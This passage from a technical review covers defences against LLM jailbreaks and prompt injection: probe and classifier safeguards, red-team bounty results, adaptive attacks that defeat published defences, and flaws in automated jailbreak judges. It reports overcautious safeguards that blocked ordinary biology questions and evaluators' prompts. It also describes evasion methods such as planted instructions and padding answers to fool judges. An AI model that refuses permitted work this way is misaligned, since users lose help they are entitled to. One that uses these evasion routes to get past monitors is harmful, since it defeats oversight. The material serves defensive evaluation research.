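and the first stage accounts for about 77% of that. With newer classifiers and faster software as well, the total came to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's cost.

As with a perplexity filter in this role, the system can't catch an attack that the first stage misses. But this first stage classifies text by its meaning, so an attack can't get through just by using ordinary wording. Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage makes a simpler check, such as whether the conversation is about biology.

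### Probes on the model's activations

The next saving came from replacing the first-stage classifier with a linear probe. The protected model already computes activations for every token it reads or writes, and the probe turns these into a score by multiplying each by a learned weight and adding up the results. If $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from all layers at token $t$, then

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

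where training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$, and $p_t$ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. This takes very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

A probe that judged each token separately would often raise a false alarm over a single odd one. During training they therefore averaged the scores over the last $M = 16$ tokens:

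$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores +10. The +10 token alone would give a probability of harm of almost 100%, but the average score is −1.25, which gives a probability of about 22%. The deployed system uses a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

The training labels caused another problem. Each label describes a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can begin innocently. If two conversations share an opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards 50% throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the tokens:

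$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe therefore only needs to produce a high score at some point. In a harmless one, the loss comes mostly from the highest-scoring tokens, which are also the ones that would wrongly stop an answer.

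The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real chatbot conversations. It let through about 1.4% of the attacks, which was better than the small classifier and nearly as good as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than either alone. Their scores were less closely correlated than those of the two separate classifiers, so each presumably caught some attacks that the other missed. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights that worked best on the test exchanges, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

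None of these recorded attacks aimed to fool a probe. Attackers who knew the design have beaten small open detectors that read activations, including the one Derya and Sunar tested. Doing this to a closed service is harder, because the company keeps the activations secret and the attacker can't compute gradients through them.

### The system on live traffic

The final version combines these parts. The probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, and the system decides using

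$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In December 2025, Anthropic ran this version in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic for further checking, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The system used about one-fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. If the old pair of classifiers increased computation by roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new system would increase it by less than 1%.

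The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The intervals in the third column are calculated from the counts.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per million queries (95% interval) | Computation, old pair = 100 | Live traffic refused |
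|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 (10 to 32) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1 to 32) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (3 to 21) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but the new design seems to explain little of that improvement. In the last column, their own version of the old pair of classifiers already has a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. The final system's clearest advantage is that it needs little compute.

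The 0.05% also includes any real attacks in the traffic, so the false-alarm rate must be lower. Even so, most flagged requests would be harmless unless attacks made up more than about one request in 4,000.

### What the vulnerability counts show

Testers found serious vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier less than half as often as in the old pair, but the counts are too small to settle which is more robust. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a steady rate, the number found follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of finding exactly $k$ when the expected number is $\mu$ is

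$$P(k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

A 95% interval excludes any $\mu$ that gives less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low. The interval for $\mu$ is 6.9 to 22.2 for 13 vulnerabilities and 0.24 to 7.2 for 2. Dividing by the number of queries gives 10 to 32 vulnerabilities per million queries for the old pair and 1 to 32 for the exchange classifier, so the second interval contains the first.

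Overlapping intervals can still hide a real difference, so a direct comparison is fairer. Testers found 15 vulnerabilities in the two systems together, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If the systems were equally robust, each vulnerability would have a 24.5% chance of turning up in the exchange classifier, and the chance of two or fewer doing so would be

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \frac{15!}{k!\,(15-k)!}\;0.245^{k}\;0.755^{\,15-k} \approx 0.25$$

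A result this favourable would therefore happen about one time in four even if the new design were no better. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and by the same calculation a result that favourable would happen about 4.5% of the time if they were no better. That is moderate evidence that the newer designs as a group are better. It doesn't show which of them is best, and the final system's interval is wide enough that the system could be weaker than the old pair.

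The true uncertainty is larger still, because one tester's discovery can lead to several similar ones, so the counts aren't independent. The systems also guarded different Claude models. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably helped the testers, which would make the later results slightly more impressive than they look.

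The reasons for the exchange classifier's design are better evidence for it than the counts are. The classifier has access to information that the old output classifier lacked, and testers had shown that attackers could exploit its absence.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that made the final system answer all eight questions in enough detail. But Anthropic's reward programme had also found no such jailbreak for the two-stage system, and expert testers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. So the programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is fairly weak evidence that none exists.

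Anthropic also ran these tests itself, from choosing the questions to grading the answers with AI models. The questions covered only weapons of mass destruction, a subject on which few ordinary users have reason to ask for detailed instructions. Harmful requests about fraud or hacking look more like normal work, so the same method might have to block far more harmless requests to give the same protection.

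### How long expert testers need

The best independent figures come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The rise from 10 minutes to over 7 hours mentioned at the start comes from the institute's tests of two leading systems on requests related to biological weapons. Testers broke the first system through a publicly known weakness but needed a new attack for the second. The institute links this progress to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers, and to faster repair of known weaknesses.

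Progress is uneven. According to Davies, who works at the institute, finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with openly available parameters were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. One reason is that anyone running an open model can switch off the classifiers around it.

More capable models were hardly any harder to attack, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a more capable model could be easier to jailbreak if it can decode a language or encoding that the weaker classifier monitoring it can't.

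Seven hours is not much for a determined group of experts, though the UK AI Security Institute expects a novice would need far longer. Automation could shorten the time. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5, for general use, has the same parameters but extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model or build competing ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), when one of these classifiers flags a request in the company's apps, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user.

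A false alarm then means a worse answer rather than no answer, which makes strict thresholds easier for a company to justify. Anthropic set very strict ones that deliberately caught probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and at first they blocked almost all questions about biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026) reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, although the same question got a normal reply soon afterwards.

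Early data reported in SecurityWeek showed that up to 5% of sessions had at least one switch. That could mean far more interruptions than on Sonnet 4.5, where 0.05% of traffic was flagged, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches by about 85%. Requests in fields such as virology and toxicology still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5, so professional biologists could not yet rely on Fable 5. Opus 5 also has classifiers that can switch a conversation to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

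Participants in Anthropic's reward programme found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours. But SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to jailbreak the model on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, its testers could also make it take several harmful steps using software tools, though not complete a long attack. The institute warned against comparing these times with those from its earlier tests, because the testing period was short and the tasks were new.

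Researchers at Amazon found another bypass that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on both models on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argues that the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous, since several weaker models could do the same things. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but also causes more false alarms in ordinary programming. The 99% applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one. Anthropic thinks that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks.

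The dispute also showed that people disagree about what counts as breaking a safeguard. When a well-known jailbreaker claimed success soon after the launch, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to give meaningful help with something like a serious cyberattack. Anthropic has since begun to develop a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its draft rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A technique that only gives access to what other tools already offer scores 0.

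Outsiders may have trouble checking such ratings. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the classifiers refused some of their test prompts or sent them to the weaker model. Anthropic later withheld Mythos 5.1, the model underlying Fable 5.1, from pre-release testing by the UK government's institute, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

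## Testing a defence against attackers who know about it

Most papers that propose a defence for language models test it on a fixed set of known jailbreaks, or against a general-purpose attack program that nobody has adapted to the defence and that gets little computing power. These tests measure resistance only to existing attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences with methods tuned to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. A defence that fails this kind of test may still make attacks harder to carry out, and researchers disagree about how useful that is.

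### Why a fixed set of attacks is an easy test

Because attack collections are public, developers may train a defence on attacks much like the ones they later use to test it. Companies also patch prompts that circulate widely. A defence can then score well by recognising a few familiar patterns, but an adaptive attacker will try something else when the familiar prompts fail.

A static test can give a perfect score even when there is no defence. Nasr and colleagues planted malicious instructions in material that GPT-5 Mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, read while doing a task. A standard attack template never worked on the model, even without an added defence, but an adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. Testing a useless filter on this model with the template would therefore have given an attack success rate of zero.

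Static tests can also rank a weaker defence higher. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two training methods, ACT and BCT, on an open model from OpenAI. BCT did better on the static tests. When an attacker trained against each defended model, attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time with BCT and 37.0% with ACT.

Researchers learned to distrust tests that only reuse old attacks after image defences were broken in 2017 and 2018. Nasr and colleagues think that adaptive testing of language-model defences is now worse than testing of image defences was a decade ago. This is partly because reusing old prompts takes much less work than running automated attacks, which are slow and unreliable.

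### Twelve defences tested again

The twelve defences were of four kinds. Some added instructions to the prompt, for example to mark which text the model should trust. Others, including circuit breakers, trained the model further. A third group used separate filters to detect attacks, and the rest relied on a check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with whichever of several automated methods they expected to work best, and for many defences they also recruited human testers.

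Two of the defences, RPO and circuit breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks. RPO adds optimised text to the prompt. Attacks on it succeeded 96% or 98% of the time, depending on the method, and attacks on circuit breakers succeeded every time. The other ten defences targeted prompt injection, and the table shows results for seven of them on two models. The attacker tried to make an assistant with access to tools such as email carry out a planted instruction.

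| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
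| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON appeared to stop the fixed attack on Gemini completely. PIGuard gave some protection against the adaptive search, but with it the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. The two defences that added instructions barely reduced the assistant's usefulness, but they gave Gemini almost no protection.

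The defences did better on GPT-5 Mini than the headline figure suggests. Attacks on that model succeeded less than 90% of the time against every defence, and Spotlighting cut the success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger budget would close the gap, but they didn't test this.

### How far the results reach

The success rates can't be used to rank the twelve defences. Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's original test, so the tasks, models and attack methods differ. They wanted to show that the original evaluations were misleading, and one working attack method per defence was enough for that.

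The evidence about jailbreaks is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it comes from only two defences. In prompt injection, a related problem, the attacker can hide a harmful instruction among routine ones, and a filter may be unable to detect that the user didn't want it. A jailbreak has to obtain content that is itself forbidden, which a filter on the answer can detect more easily. The high success rates against injection filters therefore don't apply directly to the classifiers that guard Claude, which Nasr and colleagues did not attack.

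The attackers had large computing budgets, and the automated search against filters received each filter's confidence score after every attempt. A real service would normally reveal at most whether it had blocked a request. This advantage can't explain all the successful attacks, since human testers also got past the filters hundreds of times with much less feedback.

Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix their plan of action before reading any untrusted text, because planted instructions could not succeed against them in most of the test scenarios. Such systems can do fewer kinds of task. The twelve defences that failed all try to recognise or resist attacks, so the results don't cover designs that limit what a successful attack could do.

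*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest static attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one, and reports a smaller gap. The average attack success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on a small Qwen model, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. PIGuard, MELON and a third defence from the 2025 study had low rates under static attack and reached at most 50% under adaptive attack. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models, cases and attacks. Together they make it fairly safe to say that static tests overstate how well a defence works, but they don't establish by how much.

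### Human testers and automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. They compared the participants with the automated search on 29 prompt-injection scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, and at least one participant succeeded in each.

Comparing one search with a crowd favours the crowd a little, because the search ran once per scenario, with up to 800 queries, while up to several hundred people tried independently. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. However, nobody told the participants that a defence might be present, so people who knew the design might have done better.

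Automated attackers have improved much since then. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model of the same name, trained to attack other models while those models learned to resist it. On scenarios from an earlier prompt injection competition, GPT-Red had a much higher average success rate than the human competitors. Even GPT-5.5, which had no special training for this, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it first.

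These results are compatible with those of 2025. An automated attacker can now outperform a typical human tester, but the best of several hundred people may still find an attack it misses. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may think of kinds of attack that it doesn't generate.

Their tests of GPT-5.6 show the problem with static attacks again, on a much stronger model. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack replayed from the old competition, but slightly under 4% of the new attacks that GPT-Red wrote for similar scenarios succeeded. That is a very low rate for an adaptive attack, although OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 partly on GPT-Red's attacks, and the model could do worse against an unfamiliar attacker.

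Human judgement also helps in choosing among known techniques. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI study, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, into jailbreaks. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of 1,000 random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of 500 chosen by one experienced tester. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The tester chose the combinations in advance and didn't tailor them to either model, so an expert who adapted them would presumably do better.

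### Whether a costly attack counts as protection

Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that a defence is useful if it greatly increases the computation an attacker needs. Suffix attacks already took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images, so a further increase could make them impractical for many people. They also pointed out that widely used systems such as Apple's Face ID get much of their security from keeping the model's parameters secret, a kind of protection that researchers tend to dismiss.

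Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't rely on attacks needing a lot of computation unless the amount is enormous. Cryptography can rely on this because breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone can muster. They argue that a defence doesn't offer that kind of security if a group of ordinary GPUs can break it in 24 hours.

The two groups are partly answering different questions. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence can be broken at all, while Jain and colleagues cared about how many attackers could afford to break it. A measure described in *TRACE* (2026) addresses the second question. If an attacker spends an average effort $\bar b$ on each forbidden request and succeeds on a share ASR of them, the cost per success and the strength of the defence are

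$$\hat c = \frac{\bar b}{\text{ASR}}, \qquad \text{DRI} = \frac{\hat c_{\text{defended}}}{\hat c_{\text{undefended}}}$$

A DRI of 1 means that the defence adds nothing to the attacker's cost.

The MELON defence runs the assistant a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same actions, since the instructions must then have come from planted text. In one scenario from the competition, on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of human submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% succeeded with it. The number of submissions per success therefore rose from roughly 9 to roughly 250, a DRI of about 28. MELON failed in the sense that people still got past it, but it made success much rarer.

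But the same calculation for GPT-5 with little reasoning gives a DRI of 0.8, because slightly more submissions succeeded with MELON than without it. In the automated search on Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON raised the median number of queries before a first success only from 13 to 20. The search had apparently been given MELON's design, which the human participants didn't know about. Participants kept resubmitting shorter versions of prompts that had already worked, so their success rates are an imperfect measure of difficulty. Even so, a defence that greatly hinders uninformed attackers can clearly do almost nothing to hinder informed ones.

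**A casual user** tries a few prompts from the internet and soon gives up. Making jailbreaks harder to find therefore protects against this person, and a static test is a reasonable way to measure that protection. Timm and colleagues ran their 1,500 fixed combinations in July 2026 and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one by random trial cost about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for Grok 4.5. These prices assume the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a beginner would pay.

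The difficulty of finding a jailbreak can stop protecting a model once someone publishes one that works. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's 10-minute jailbreak used a publicly known weakness. Users can also switch to a less protected model, so one company's strong safeguards do little if a competitor's similarly capable model has weak ones.

**A determined expert** can use a day of GPU time on an attack, but may not need it. Davies says his team at the UK institute needs about 30 minutes to jailbreak some companies' latest models and about five hours for others. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. A universal jailbreak works on many requests, so seven hours of work reused for 100 questions comes to about four minutes per question.

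Nasr and colleagues' view fits this attacker better. The effort needed to find an attack still matters if every request needs a new search, or if the company notices hundreds of failed attempts and closes the account. Tests that allow unlimited queries don't measure the protection that closing accounts provides.

A state would hardly notice the price of a GPU-day, so only a defence that took as much computation to break as cryptography does would stop it. A state willing to wait could also avoid the company's defences altogether by using an openly available model. The UK AI Security Institute put these models four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025, and their refusals are cheap to remove.

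The institute still sees value in delay, because good safeguards on the most capable models create what it calls an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and companies can prepare for a dangerous capability before it becomes cheap and widely available. This is a better argument for making attacks harder than any claim that doing so will stop a well-funded attacker, but it depends on attacks staying hard. Jain and colleagues asked whether anyone could prove a minimum amount of computation needed to attack a given defence. Without such a proof, researchers know only how much computation the best attack tried so far needed.

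### How to judge a claim that a defence works

The failures of past evaluations suggest a procedure for testing a new defence, or for reading someone else's results.

1. **Fix the attacker's access and budget.** The test should specify what the attacker knows, what feedback each attempt returns, and how many queries or dollars are available, and then give an attacker on the undefended model the same. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many comparisons leave each attack at its original search settings, so a method may look stronger only because it used more queries. Success rates at several budgets show whether the attacker had run out of ideas or only out of queries.

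Readers also need to know the search budget to interpret a failure to find a successful attack. If a random combination of techniques works with probability $p$, the chance that 1,000 in a row fail is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is still 5% when $p$ is 0.3%. Timm and colleagues sampled from more than 100 million combinations. Even if 300,000 of them worked on Fable 5, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 5% chance of missing them all.

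2. **Attack the assumption behind the defence.** A perplexity filter assumes that attacks contain improbable text, so the test needs fluent attacks. SmoothLLM assumes that attacks are fragile, so the test needs attacks that survive typos. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) follows this principle by searching for fluent prompts that directly target the quantity each defence computes. It presents the results as a harder test than the original papers set, and not as a correction of them. That is a fair way to treat older work, since a defence can pass the test it was designed for and still fail this one.

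3. **Include people, and tell them about the defence.** Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, because they are often best placed to know its weaknesses. They also recommend publishing the code and making the system easy for others to attack. Human testing is expensive, so automated attacks can cover more cases while people look for strategies that the programs miss.

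4. **Check the scorer against human judgement.** Timm and colleagues had people label 600 answers. Their automated scorer wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6% of the real successes. An error of that size can hide a serious problem. At that rate, a jailbreak that really worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% and fall short of the 75% needed to count as universal. Automated attackers can also learn to exploit a scorer's faults, so somebody should read the apparent successes.

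5. **Report false positives and test every new version.** A model can look robust because it refuses more of everything. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 2.72% on Fable 5, but much of Fable 5's apparent advantage against adaptive search came from declining to engage. The rate then rose to 8.19% in a minor update, so even a careful result may not hold for the next release.

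## Measuring harmful answers and lost usefulness

Every attack success rate depends on the judge that scored the answers. In one 2026 comparison, the same type of attack succeeded 96.0%, 62.7% or 2.7% of the time under three different scoring methods. The best automated judges agree with people on about nine answers in ten, but they do much worse on disputed answers, and some are easy to fool. It is also difficult to measure how much less useful a defence makes a model for ordinary users, because each of the common tests can miss a serious loss.

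### Why text is harder to score than images

A computer can check millions of image classifications against their correct labels, and so detect when a classifier has called a cat a dog. A chatbot's answer to a harmful request has no such label. The answer may refuse, agree and then ramble, offer general background, give instructions that may or may not work, or do several of these in turn. Schwinn and colleagues add that people disagree about what is harmful, partly because their cultures and values differ. Even a careful reader may be unable to tell how dangerous an answer is. Rando and colleagues point out that non-experts struggle to judge whether instructions for a bomb would work.

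MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, gives each answer two scores in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). One, from 0 to 2, measures whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the other measures how much practical help it gives. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either score makes the answer unsafe, so an answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it is still unsafe. Nine people scored the same 40 answers. Their agreement on the final verdict was 0.88, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two scores.

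### From refusal phrases to rubrics

The simplest method, which Jain and colleagues used in 2023, is to search the model's answer for stock refusal phrases. It needs almost no computation and always gives the same result for the same answer, but it doesn't check whether the answer contains anything harmful.

Later methods use a language model as the judge. Some researchers fine-tune a model on answers that people have labelled, and others give a general-purpose model written instructions for judging. Either kind of judge can recognise an unusual refusal or an irrelevant answer, but a yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a vague answer from a detailed one.

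A rubric divides the verdict into parts. The best-known example comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). A model decides whether the answer refuses, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

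where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer that doesn't refuse and gets 4 for convincing but 2 for specific scores $(0.75+0.25)/2 = 0.5$.

A newer method, JADES, uses a rubric specific to each harmful request. It breaks the request into smaller questions, gives each a weight, and scores how well the answer deals with each. Anthropic also graded answers question by question when it tested its classifiers.

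An invented example shows how much the method matters. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to harmful requests, and three judges each apply their own rule without error:

| Kind of answer | Number | No refusal phrase | Harmful content on the topic | Specific and convincing help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 40 | – | – | – |
| Refusal in unusual words | 10 | Success | – | – |
| Rambling, or repeating the question | 15 | Success | – | – |
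| Harmful but vague | 20 | Success | Success | – |
| Harmful and detailed | 15 | Success | Success | Success |
| **Success rate** | | **60%** | **35%** | **15%** |

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the answers are scored. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tried eight attacks on three open models, using 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu. Of this attack's 150 combinations of request and model, 144 counted as successes when answers were checked for refusal phrases, 94 when a fine-tuned classifier scored them, and 4 when a judge used the StrongREJECT rubric. The researchers also read the 50 Vicuna answers that a scoring model had selected, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

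The attack produced several answers per request and the three methods chose among them differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the judge. A simple correction also cannot convert one rate into another. An attack based on layers of fiction had a success rate of 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the rubric.

A crude judge can also create apparent differences between models. Niloy and Rahaman found success rates of 16.8% on Llama-3-8B and 40.8% on Llama-3.1-8B when they matched refusal phrases. Most of the gap arose because the curly-apostrophe fault led them to count at least 49 of the newer model's refusals as successes. With a language model as judge, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. That judge's results depended heavily on how harmful an answer had to be to count as a success. Across seven models, it rated 29.1% of answers at least partly harmful but only 2.6%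 fully harmful.

### How often judges are wrong

Souly and colleagues compared nine automated methods with human ratings of 1,361 answers, produced by 17 jailbreaks on four models. Five people rated each answer, and the median rating served as the reference. The table shows five of the methods, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column compares each method's ranking of the jailbreaks with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

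| Method | Average bias | Average size of error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 rating how harmful the answer is | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

Six of the seven older or competing methods overestimated how often jailbreaks succeeded, although the HarmBench classifier did so only slightly. The method based on refusal phrases performed worst and tended to rank less effective jailbreaks higher. Many of the near-perfect success rates in early papers were therefore probably far too high. The rubric's designers ran this test, but a later and more independent comparison supports their main result.

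*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. On the first set, JADES agreed with people 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. The designers of JADES had created that set, but JADES also did best on the second. The second set contained no refusals, and people had labelled only 73 of its 330 answers as successful jailbreaks. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, was 85.5% accurate on this set, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false. A judge that called every answer a failure would have been 78% accurate. *JailMeter* (2026) found on the same set that giving a judge detailed instructions worked much better than simply asking it for a verdict.

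*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic. It used 6,642 human labels to test four judges, including the HarmBench classifier, and found that on average they did little better than guessing. On one group of answers, from Llama-3.1-8B, the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time. Averaging several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

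The two studies used very different sets of answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the easy refusals. Its results show that judges struggle with doubtful cases, but they don't establish that judges perform this badly overall. Doubtful cases still matter a great deal, because few attacks clearly succeed against a strong defence, so false positives can make up a large share of the recorded successes.

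More attempts make the problem worse, because each one raises the chance of a false alarm as well as the attacker's chance of success. If a judge wrongly flags only 2% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless answers is 87%. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of their 50 harmful requests 100 times, with no jailbreak. Matching refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, and the rubric judge counted 25. The model had refused every request when asked once, so some of these successes may show a real weakness, but the answers also included incoherent and unrelated text.

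*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying an attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, an attack that samples very many answers had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. The correction is rough because it ignores harmful answers that the judge missed. Collecting several flagged answers to each request, instead of stopping at the first, makes the result more reliable.

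A judge's published error rates may not apply to the answers it scores in a benchmark. Maple and colleagues report that their judge wrongly flags 37.9% of safe answers and misses 16.4% of harmful ones. At those rates, even a perfectly safe model would appear to give unsafe answers 37.9% of the time. But the judge marked 18.65% of the benchmark's answers under attack as unsafe, so the answers used to measure its errors must have been unrepresentative of those in the benchmark. Subtracting the published error from the benchmark's results would therefore be wrong.

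### Judges that are easy to fool, or too similar to the defence

The wording of an answer can change whether a classifier labels it harmful, even when the content stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in the style of a story. People gave the rewritten answers the same labels as the originals, but the share of harmful answers that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 12% to 36%.

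Deliberate manipulation had a larger effect. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges at first, missed 2% of the harmful answers. When Eiras and colleagues added harmless text before and after each answer, WildGuard missed all of them. A model that happens to surround harmful content with harmless text could therefore seem safer than it is.

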